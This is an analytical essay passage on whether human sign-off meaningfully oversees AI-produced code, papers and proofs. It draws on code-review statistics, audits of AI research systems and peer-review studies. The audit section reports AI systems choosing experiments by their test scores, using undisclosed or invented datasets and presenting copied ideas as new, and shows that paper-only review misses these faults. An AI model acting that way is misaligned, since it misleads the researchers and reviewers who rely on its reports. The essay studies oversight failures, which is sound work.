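Many US states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds, and every PxDx denial had a doctor's signature. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies with similar requirements. It found that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies make it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm. An agency can answer complaints about the algorithm's errors by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch them, even if nobody has tested whether that person can.

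Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow it. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove people from the process. His proposal would shift the burden of proof to agencies from critics, who now have to show that the human check is failing, often without access to records like Cigna's.

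The person who signs may also take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this role to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. The Asiana investigators partly avoided this by also criticising Boeing and the airline, though all four of their probable causes concern the crew's actions.

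A junior researcher who signs off on an agent's paper could be in the same position. If the laboratory allows ten minutes to review each paper and one turns out to be false, the signature makes it easy to blame the researcher, who had no say in the number of agents or the deadline. Elish's argument is weaker for a senior scientist who set up the arrangement and chose not to read the results.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

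Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after learning about commission errors. Article 14 is stricter for some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, and in most cases requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, but each pair worked together with the same aid, so separate checks might help more. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for review or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

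The article will seldom apply to AI-produced research. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and most uses of a general-purpose agent in a laboratory are not on its high-risk list. Universities, journals and funders will therefore mostly write their own rules. If they followed Green, then before relying on human sign-off, a laboratory would have to show, for example with seeded errors, that its reviewers reject flawed work more often than sound work when reviewing at their normal speed.

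## Code review records before and after AI coding agents

A laboratory that wanted to test its reviewers as Green suggests could start with its code, because programmers already document approvals in detail. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code by opening a pull request, which others can review before somebody merges the change into the main version. GitHub, a widely used site for this work, records who opened the request, who approved it and when, what they wrote, and whether anyone later reversed the change.

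Code review leaves better records than other parts of AI research. A scientist can accept an agent's hypothesis or its reading of a graph and leave no record except a name on the finished paper. Code is also a large part of what AI contributes to AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Those companies' internal review records are private, so the evidence comes from public projects and one commercial firm that gave researchers access.

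### Review before AI agents

Bodkin and colleagues cite Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), which found that reviewers' main difficulty is understanding the change. They also cite McIntosh and colleagues (2014), who studied three open-source projects and found that low participation in review predicted more defects after release. This correlation doesn't prove that review prevents defects, since a neglected part of a program might get little review and little testing.

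Finding defects is only one purpose of code review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which review also spread knowledge of the code and helped newcomers learn it. Even if an unread change does no immediate harm, it may therefore leave the team with fewer people who can judge later changes.

Code review was often light even before AI coding agents arrived. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2013 that found brief discussions, few reviewers and rapid approvals. Any decline since then therefore began from a modest standard.

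### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

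The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Over the whole study, the share of pull requests the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times from early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

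The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, which He et al. define as one that includes a comment written by a person, fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

Combined with the growth in volume, these percentages do not show that people were writing far fewer comments. The table starts from 100 pull requests and ten reviewers in early 2025 and assumes that the starting percentages apply to that period.

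| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Requests with a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Requests with only silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| Requests with no human review | 11 | 99 |
| Commented requests per reviewer | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Silent approvals per reviewer | 5.0 | 9.7 |

Reviewers each commented on slightly more pull requests than before, but not nearly enough to keep up. Direct measurements by He and colleagues agree with this rough calculation. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company's capacity for substantive review seems to have been fairly fixed, and almost all the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

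In the worked model, a reviewer who needs time just to understand an output does best by reading a few outputs properly and skipping the rest. These reviewers may have divided their attention in a similar way, but they also approved many of the pull requests they didn't comment on.

Pull requests that nobody reviewed differ from those that a person approved silently. Late in the study, the company began to let AI systems review and approve some changes automatically. This openly removes the human check, whereas a careless silent approval leaves a record that suggests a person checked. Automatic approval is also easier to see in the records and easier to reverse.

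### How quickly review changed

Most of this change happened in less than a year. AI was reviewing more pull requests than humans were within months of the June 2025 announcement. The share of pull requests written by AI rose most steeply after November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from the first saved change to the merge. This figure improved in early 2026 because the company sent a smaller share of its changes through substantive human review. Among pull requests that did receive such a review, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before volume rose sharply.

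The size of the decline depends on the starting month. Among merged pull requests alone, the share with substantive review had peaked at about 48% before the announcement, so measuring from that peak gives a larger decline than measuring from 39%.

He and colleagues have stronger evidence about output than about review. They could compare how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. But they have only one company-wide series of review rates over time, so they can't separate the effect of AI from that of the productivity target. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new repositories (separate collections of code), so a firm with a smaller budget or older software might see a slower change.

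### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues, who propose auditing whether AI researchers understand the work they approve, collected data closer to AI research. They examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared the first quarter of 2024, which predates the coding agents they could detect, with the nine months to June 2026.

By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traceable AI use. This is a minimum, because many tools leave no mark on the code they produce. Regular contributors were also submitting more code, with a median increase of 183%.

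A few dozen accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. Bodkin and colleagues analysed these accounts separately, because people can use them to submit automated changes in bulk.

| | Human-reviewed, early 2024 | Human-reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% | 3.9–4.1 | 1.8 |
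| AI use detected | none | 71% | none | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

For ordinary accounts without detected AI, the share with human review hardly changed. Review coverage didn't fall in these projects as it did across the company, even though their contributors were also producing more. But human reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines of reviewed code.

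Part of that fall comes from longer pull requests. By Bodkin and colleagues' totals, the average reviewed pull request without detected AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while its comments fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Comments per line fell by about 54%, but comments per pull request fell by only about 24%. In June 2026, pull requests with detected AI also averaged about 1.1 comments, although they were longer, at about 770 lines.

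Reviewers didn't write more when they had more code to review. However, Bodkin and colleagues' line counts include files that software generates and nobody would normally read. If those files account for much of the growth, the number of comments per line matters less than it would if every additional line needed reading.

Missing review is clearest among the high-volume accounts. Their share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. In June 2026, they produced about 15% of all merges but nearly 39% of merges without human review. Most of the reviews they did receive had no comments on specific lines of code.

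Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume and didn't check whether they were using AI. The set of active projects also changed. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts' pull requests in June 2026, about the same as in some months of early 2024. The steep overall fall therefore comes largely from projects outside that group.

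### The gap that disappears

In the same month, people had reviewed 79% of pull requests without detected AI and 71% of those with it. These percentages count every pull request equally, so projects that merge thousands of them dominate the result. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each project by its number of core contributors, the rates were 78.2% without detected AI and 78.1% with it.

Suppose one project has five core contributors, who together merge 1,000 AI-written changes and review half of them. A second project has 45 core contributors, who together merge the same number but review 90% of them. The review rate across all 2,000 changes is 70%. If each project's rate is weighted by its number of contributors, the average is 86%, because most contributors work on the project with the higher rate.

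The first percentage is the better measure of how much unreviewed AI code is entering these projects, because a flaw can do damage whether five people or 45 maintain the project. The second is more informative about whether a typical contributor works on a project that gives AI-written code less review. On this evidence, the typical contributor doesn't, and the shortfall in review is concentrated in a minority of very productive projects.

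### Who counts as a reviewer

Results differ even more among studies of code from AI agents. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) added a large sample of human-written pull requests from the same projects. They separated pull requests opened by an agent's own account from those opened by a person who had worked with an agent. Agarwal and colleagues used another public collection and followed projects over time.

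| Study | Pull requests | Share with no human review | What counted as human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agent-written | 84% | A recorded comment from a person |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, opened by a person using an agent | 79% | A comment or review from someone other than the author |
| Gao and colleagues | Closed, opened by an agent's account | 1.3% | The same |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, agent-written, early 2026 | about 14% | Any human review |
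| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged, AI use detected, June 2026 | 29% | A formal review by someone other than the author |
| He and colleagues | All at one company, April 2026 | 32% | Any human review, including silent approval |

In Duma and colleagues' sample, 61% of pull requests had no recorded review, and AI systems alone had reviewed another 23%. But Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they couldn't tell a silent approval from no review. By the same standard, about 79% of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company would have lacked human review in April 2026, instead of 32%.

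Gao and colleagues' two results differ because of whose account opened the pull request. A programmer who asks an agent for a change and then opens the pull request is its author, so their own check doesn't count as a review. If the agent's account opens it, the same programmer can count as an outside reviewer, though the code might get the same scrutiny in both cases.

This can't explain everything, because Gao and colleagues applied the same rule to people who worked without AI. Only 19.8% of merged pull requests from that group lacked outside review, compared with 79% from people who used agents. The contrast was greatest for contributors who had written none of a project's existing code. Among these contributors, about 87% of merged AI-assisted pull requests had no outside review, compared with 23% of human-written ones. This is surprising because maintainers normally check strangers'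 work more closely.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the AI-assisted changes may have been easier. They also didn't link usernames belonging to the same person, so a maintainer with a second account could look like a newcomer. Neither explanation has been tested against the changes.

Whether a pull request gets a recorded review depends at least as much on the project as on whether a person or an agent wrote the code. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with both kinds of pull request in their sample, the share of agents' pull requests without any recorded review dropped from 61% to 29%. In those projects, people left a recorded review on 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. In the excluded projects, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review.

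Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as independent. The 40.1% figure may be the most relevant one for research, because a scientist who asks an agent for an experiment and then approves the result is in the same position as that developer. The scientist didn't write the code, so there is something to review, but they chose the task and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it.

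### Signs that people are still checking

The clearest contrary evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written code. This decline is the opposite of what happened at He and colleagues' company, and it means that results from mid-2025 may not describe later practice.

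One possible explanation is that the first agent users were enthusiasts merging their own work, and agents later spread to teams that already required review. At the company, people were reviewing 89% of pull requests at the start, and the number of pull requests then grew faster than the number of reviewers. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation.

*Habituation at the Gate* also seems to conflict with this trend, since it found that individual reviewers approved more of agents' code and commented less as they gained experience. Both findings could be true, because a project that begins to require approval for every agent-written change will have fewer unreviewed merges even if each reviewer gradually becomes less thorough.

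AI-written code also attracts more discussion in some comparisons. At the company, He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the final decision. They were just as likely to be reviewed by a human and didn't go through more rounds of human review.

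These results are compatible with the overall decline, because comparing pull requests from the same month removes any change that affects them all. If people wrote half as many comments on all code in 2026 as in 2025, AI-written code could still receive 9% more comments than other code in each month. By April 2026, only about one pull request in ten lacked the AI label, so the comparison group had become small and perhaps unusual.

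The extra 20% is calendar time, which includes nights, other work and waiting for the author to reply, so it doesn't show that anyone spent longer reading. He and his colleagues interpret the additional comments as a sign that reviewers were more engaged, which is plausible, but they couldn't measure reading time.

Gao and colleagues found an average of 3.25 comments on merged pull requests from agents' own accounts, slightly more than on human-written ones. They also cite Chouchen and colleagues, who found that pull requests involving AI tended to be larger and took longer to review because they needed more revision.

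But some comments on an agent's work are instructions rather than judgements of it. Duma and colleagues found that 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as to fix a fault or run a test, compared with 2% on human-written ones. Excluding those instructions and other commands to automated tools, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one in the same projects. Some instructions do come from careful reading, since a person has to notice a fault before asking an agent to fix it, but others only restart a failed test.

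### What a silent approval can mean

A reviewer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without commenting. A short documentation fix may not need a comment, and colleagues who sit together may discuss a change aloud. Duma and colleagues warn that a lack of comments doesn't prove that a change had no oversight.

A review comment doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the change. Duma and colleagues' category for direct human review includes messages such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). They tried to separate such messages from technical feedback but couldn't do so reliably. He and colleagues count any review with a human-written comment as substantive, so an approval from someone who wrote "lgtm" without reading the change could count.

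For this reason, a change in the rate of silent approval is more informative than its level at one time. At the company, silent approvals made up about half of all pull requests both before and after the surge in AI-written code, so the level alone would suggest that nothing had changed. The doubling of silent approvals per reviewer is harder to explain innocently. Simpler changes might have given reviewers less to say, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The records can't rule out that the AI tools were producing longer code with fewer faults, or that the AI reviewers had already raised the obvious objections, but neither explanation would show that people were reading the code.

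If a laboratory made the comment rate a target, the rate would also become less informative, because reviewers could meet the target by adding a sentence to each approval.

### What a stable revert rate can mean

At the company, reverts (pull requests that undo earlier changes) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests over time, and a developer's own share didn't rise after they adopted AI. If careless approval were letting many more faults through, we might expect more reverts.

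He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. They were also about five points more likely to add a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test is coarse because a bug fix followed about 45% of pull requests within a week, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether it repaired the change in question.

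*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with 2,275 human-written ones in open-source Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. However, people used the agents mainly for repetitive, well-structured tasks, which probably carry less risk than average.

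These findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues interpret their own results the same way. The findings are much weaker evidence that reviewers were catching faults. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it rather than write a fix. Studies that identify bug-causing changes also depend on someone having found the bugs.

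Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes a company merges have a serious flaw, and the company discovers and reverts two of them. Weaker review then lets the number of flawed changes rise to 15, but fewer people now understand the code, so the company still discovers and reverts only two. The revert rate stays at 2%, while the number of undiscovered flaws rises from eight per 100 changes to 13.

The revert rate could stay constant even if people had stopped checking. Automated tests and AI reviewers might have taken over the useful part of the checking, which would be good news about AI review. Or human reviewers might never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, so losing their attention would have little effect on the rate. That would mean many approvals were already close to nominal before the agents arrived.

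The rejection difference would help to separate these possibilities, but these datasets don't show which pull requests were flawed when reviewers approved them. The merge rate can't substitute for it. The company's rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which could mean that reviewers became better at finding faults or that they rejected more sound work.

Code is also easier to correct than most research, because developers may learn of a bad change from tests or users and can usually undo it quickly. But the experiment in T10 ran to completion, so a team that looked only at crashes and reverts would have had no reason to question its code.

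## Audits of papers and proofs produced by AI

Code records show only the mistakes that someone noticed and reversed. Auditors of AI-written papers search for mistakes, so their results are better evidence of what got past review. The audits also differ in what reviewers could see and what they were looking for, and both seem to matter a great deal.

### Three papers at a workshop

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by the AI Scientist to a 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop covered the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had failed to improve it. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones.

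One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned, because an AI had written it. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance. According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the successful paper took about 15 hours and cost roughly $140 to produce.

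The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the AI's three papers had the same 70% chance as any other, at most one would be accepted about 22% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether these papers were better or worse than the human ones, and even weaker evidence about whether the reviewers noticed their flaws.

In their own review, the developers similarly judged that one paper was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference. They list common faults in the AI Scientist's work, including underdeveloped ideas, code that doesn't implement the main idea, errors in experiments, inaccurate citations, and figures that appear in both the main text and the appendix. A reader can spot a duplicated figure in the paper itself, but usually has to open the code to find out that it tests a different idea.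 The developers had done this before they chose these three papers, so the workshop reviewers were judging work already screened for one of its worst faults.

Unscreened output can be much worse. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an independent test of the AI Scientist in which coding errors stopped five of the 12 proposed experiments. The other seven produced manuscripts, four of which had incorrect or invented numbers.

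### Faults that the finished paper hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested the second version of the AI Scientist and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, for four kinds of bad research practice. They invented a task that the systems' language models were unlikely to have seen in training. Each example was a sequence of coloured shapes, to be accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red fourth shape and an even number of squares. Because they controlled the rules and the data, they knew what an honest result could look like.

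| Bad practice | How the researchers tested for it | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks (standard test problems) | Offered 20 benchmarks of varying difficulty and asked for four | Agent Laboratory usually took the first four listed. The AI Scientist favoured easy ones when it could see the best existing scores |
| Using test data in training | Made 20% or 30% of the labels wrong, which put a ceiling on honest accuracy | Neither clearly did this, but both often used smaller or invented datasets without saying so |
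| Choosing a flattering measure | Defined two equally valid measures and made them disagree | Neither clearly did this, but the order of the instructions affected the choice, and the AI Scientist sometimes used neither measure |
| Reporting the best of many attempts | Reversed the test scores of five candidate experiments | Both moved towards the candidates with the best test scores |

The last practice is the most serious. Researchers set some data aside to test how a method performs on examples that played no part in developing it. If they try many methods on the test data and report only the best, luck inflates the score. Suppose five methods are no better than guessing, and each answers 100 yes-or-no questions. Their scores will average about 50%, but the best of the five will typically score about 56%. A paper that reports only that method makes it look slightly better than guessing.

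To test whether Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist used test scores to choose which experiment to report, Luo and colleagues ranked five candidate experiments by their results during development. Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked one 78.5% of the time when its test score was also the best, but only 43.5% of the time when the researchers had swapped the test scores to make it the worst. After the same swap, the AI Scientist chose the bottom-ranked candidate almost half the time. This happened because both systems were designed to give the test scores to the component that makes the choice.

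The undisclosed datasets are just as hard to detect from the paper alone. Some accuracies were higher than the reference score the researchers had supplied because the system had tested its method on part of the data or on data it had made up, but a reader would see only a good score on what appeared to be the intended test.

### What a reader of the paper alone can approve

Luo and colleagues then tested how well a language model auditor could detect these four practices and a fifth, undisclosed changes to the dataset, using written rules for each. Half of the projects it examined had the fault in question, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The auditor classified 53.7% of projects correctly when it had only the paper, and 81.5% when it also had the logs and code.

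The rejection difference is the percentage of flawed projects an auditor flags minus the percentage of sound projects it flags. When half the projects are flawed, this equals twice the auditor's percentage accuracy minus 100. The auditor's difference was therefore about 7 points when it saw only the paper and 63 points when it saw the full record. The published scores imply that, when it saw only the paper, it flagged roughly a third of the flawed projects and a quarter of the sound ones.

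The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers built the test. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted examples by altering code, intermediate results or logs. If an alteration didn't affect the paper's text, no one could have found the fault by reading the paper. But two of the five faults occurred without being planted, and the full record improved detection of all five. A bigger limitation is that no people took part. A specialist might notice an implausible result that the language model accepted, or might give up on a long log that the model read to the end.

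The finding is discouraging for anyone who reviews only the paper, because it applies even to careful reviewers. A reader may notice that a paper contradicts itself, but can't check the text against an experiment that it never mentions. A conscientious reviewer could spend a day on the manuscript and still approve sound work and work with faults like these at nearly the same rate. By the rejection test, that approval would be close to nominal.

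High marks from an automated reviewer don't solve the problem if that reviewer also works from the paper. Pal and Mueller report that an automated service scored about three-quarters of the first 103 papers by the Fully Automated Research System at a level they class as acceptable. They caution that their tool, which organises those reviews, doesn't validate scientific claims.

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require complete logs and code with AI-generated papers, and suggest that AI can help people read these files. But reviewers can have the files and still miss a problem, just as Manzey's engineering students opened the right readings and missed the contradiction. Reviewers would probably do better with a few specific questions to take to the log, each with a definite answer that the paper may leave out. They could ask how many versions of the experiment ran, whether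 the choice between them used the test scores, and whether the number of test examples in the log matches the number in the paper.

### Copied ideas

An auditor can't tell from a log whether somebody else had the idea first. For *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for similarities between 50 AI-generated research documents and existing work. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper, matching its method step by step, or borrowed heavily from one. The researchers who wrote the original papers checked these cases. The documents didn't credit their sources. Luo and colleagues, citing the study, note that this kind of copying can get past conventional plagiarism detectors.

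Earlier studies had instead asked experts how novel and feasible the ideas were. In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), language processing researchers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. Someone rating novelty can compare an idea with whatever comes to mind instead of searching for its source, so an idea copied from work they don't know looks original.

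Gupta and Pruthi didn't give half their experts the old question, and the studies used different sets of documents, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. Experts told to find similarities may also see too many. Checking with the original authors helps, but it doesn't settle every case, because authors may be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's. The experts could also have missed sources they didn't know, so 24% may be too low.

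Still, the result suggests a simple change to approval forms. Reviewers can answer "Is this idea new?" without a search, so the form could instead ask them to name the closest earlier paper and explain how the new method differs from it, which they can't do honestly without searching. The AI system's own answer isn't enough, because in the independent test described above, the AI Scientist presented established techniques as new.

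### Two rejections by people who knew the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert reviewers judged AI-produced papers closely and rejected them. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agent had six days and $3,000 for model usage, plus computing credits for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

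Without help, the agent reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, called its main inference "a huge leap". The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found the choice of methods "bizarre" and thought the results looked chosen after the fact. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow, even though Kirgis and colleagues had asked the agent to make it more accessible.

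Two rejections don't prove that the review was substantive. Neither paper was sound, so there are no rejection rates for sound and unsound papers to compare, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have produced the same scores. The reasons for the rejections are better evidence, because the experts identified particular faults. An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had noticed many of the same ones, such as hand-picked test cases. The experts also credited the literature review and a few minor findings.

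The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agent responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of trying a different approach. It also gave too much weight to an external AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. The human reviewers differed from the AI reviewer mostly in emphasis. They singled out the faults that ruined the paper, while the AI reviewer listed them among many small ones. Someone deciding whether to approve a paper needs to know which faults matter most.

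Several features of the study probably helped the experts. The most important may be that they had spent months on the same question. They had their own answer, so they knew which experiments would have been informative and which objections mattered. This condition is also the hardest to reproduce, since a scientist usually gives an agent a question because nobody in the laboratory has answered it.

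The reviewers also had time. Kirgis and colleagues say this kind of grading takes days, which is one reason they studied only two papers. At the pace Pal and Mueller reported, an agent could write another 19 papers during a two-day review. The reviewers had little to lose by rejecting a paper, because they already had papers of their own. A supervisor who rejects an agent's paper gives up a possible publication and the money already spent on it.

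The reviewers knew an AI had written the work, which may have made them more alert or less generous. They may also have preferred their own approach to the agent's. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possible biases and have released the reviews and material from the experiments so that other experts can judge.

The agent's honest reporting made the reviewers' task easier. When the research team read the agent's code and work records, they found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look stronger. It had dropped its more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Reviewers could therefore see from the papers that a sweeping conclusion rested on a few small experiments. The same experts might have been much worse at finding the faults in Luo's study, because the papers in that study concealed them.

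The study doesn't show which of these conditions mattered most, because it didn't vary them. A laboratory could learn more by giving an agent a question that the laboratory has just answered but not yet published. The original team would grade the agent's paper, as would colleagues in the same field who hadn't worked on the question, with each group working separately. If the colleagues missed faults that the original team found, the laboratory would have some idea how much its reviewers ordinarily miss when they approve a paper. The test would also need to include some sound papers. Kirgis and colleagues got similar failures from a second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, but newer models may write better papers.

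### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the reviewer

In mathematics, formal proofs can remove much of the reviewer's work. A formal proof expresses both the theorem and the argument in a precise language, so that a program such as Lean can check that every step follows from the rules. If the program accepts the proof, nobody has to search it for gaps in the reasoning, whether it is two pages long or 200. By OpenAI's count, about 42% of the main results in the 722 manuscripts it released in October 2026 had a formal version.

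A formal proof covers every case of its theorem, while a test suite tries only particular cases. Accepting the proof also doesn't require trusting the AI that wrote it, because Lean checks every proof by the same rules.

The reviewer still has to check that the formal theorem is the one the paper claims, as Eigner's 0.37 example showed. Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, which is convenient for writing proofs. Lean will therefore accept a proof that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, with x = 0 as the example, although no such number exists in ordinary mathematics. The proof contains no error, but a reader who sees only "a solution exists, verified in Lean" would draw the wrong conclusion.

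A theorem can also be true because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, since there are no such primes and so no exceptions. A research theorem may begin with a page of technical conditions, two of which may conflict in a way only a specialist would notice. A good test is to ask the author for one concrete object that satisfies all the conditions. The author should usually be able to supply one, unless finding one is itself an open problem.

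Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, so a reviewer can quickly see whether the author has added an unproved one or left a step unfinished. The reviewer should also compare the formal theorem with the abstract, because an author may formalise a special case and then describe the general result. Lean does not check whether the theorem is new or worth proving.

Reading a formal statement takes far less time than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language. If the same AI wrote the paper and the formal statement, both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the problem, a danger Eigner and colleagues described for tools in general. A mathematician can guard against this by writing their own formal statement before seeing the AI's, then asking for a proof that the two are equivalent.

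If each manuscript had one main result, about 300 of the 722 would have a formal version and about 420 would not. A reviewer would have to check those 420 entirely by traditional means, and technical difficulty would slow that work as much as ever. The formal proofs of the other results could also make these manuscripts look safer than they are. Lee and See's idea of specificity applies here, because a reader may come to trust the whole release when only part of it has been formally checked.

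Mathematicians have had very little time to examine the release, and the first reports of errors or confirmations will be hard to interpret. Specialists will naturally turn to the most famous problems, so an obscure manuscript with no reported errors may have had no readers. Random samples would be more informative, drawn separately from the results with formal proofs and those without. If specialists found no serious error in 30 randomly chosen manuscripts, an error rate of nearly 10% would still be consistent with that result.

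## Journal and conference peer review as submissions grow

Peer reviewers were missing most of the serious errors in medical papers long before AI could write papers. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, sent a paper with eight deliberate errors to about 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, and according to *The Peer Review Process*, none noticed more than five. Reviewers found no more errors when they signed their reports or when they didn't know who wrote the paper. Signing a report is a form of accountability, and accountability also had little effect on Mosier's pilots.

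Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors, and *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, respectively. At the rate of 2.58 out of nine, three reviewers would together find about 64% of the major errors if every error were equally hard to spot. The real figure would be lower because reviewers would tend to find the same easy errors.

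Reviewers caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. This suggests that flaws influenced their decisions, although reviewers who have already decided to reject a paper have more reason to list its faults. All three papers were flawed, so the results don't show whether reviewers reject flawed papers more often than sound ones.

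The counts may understate what reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from the eight-error test recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, so a short list can still lead to the right decision. More worryingly, *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an experiment in which 68% of reviewers didn't realise that a fictitious paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

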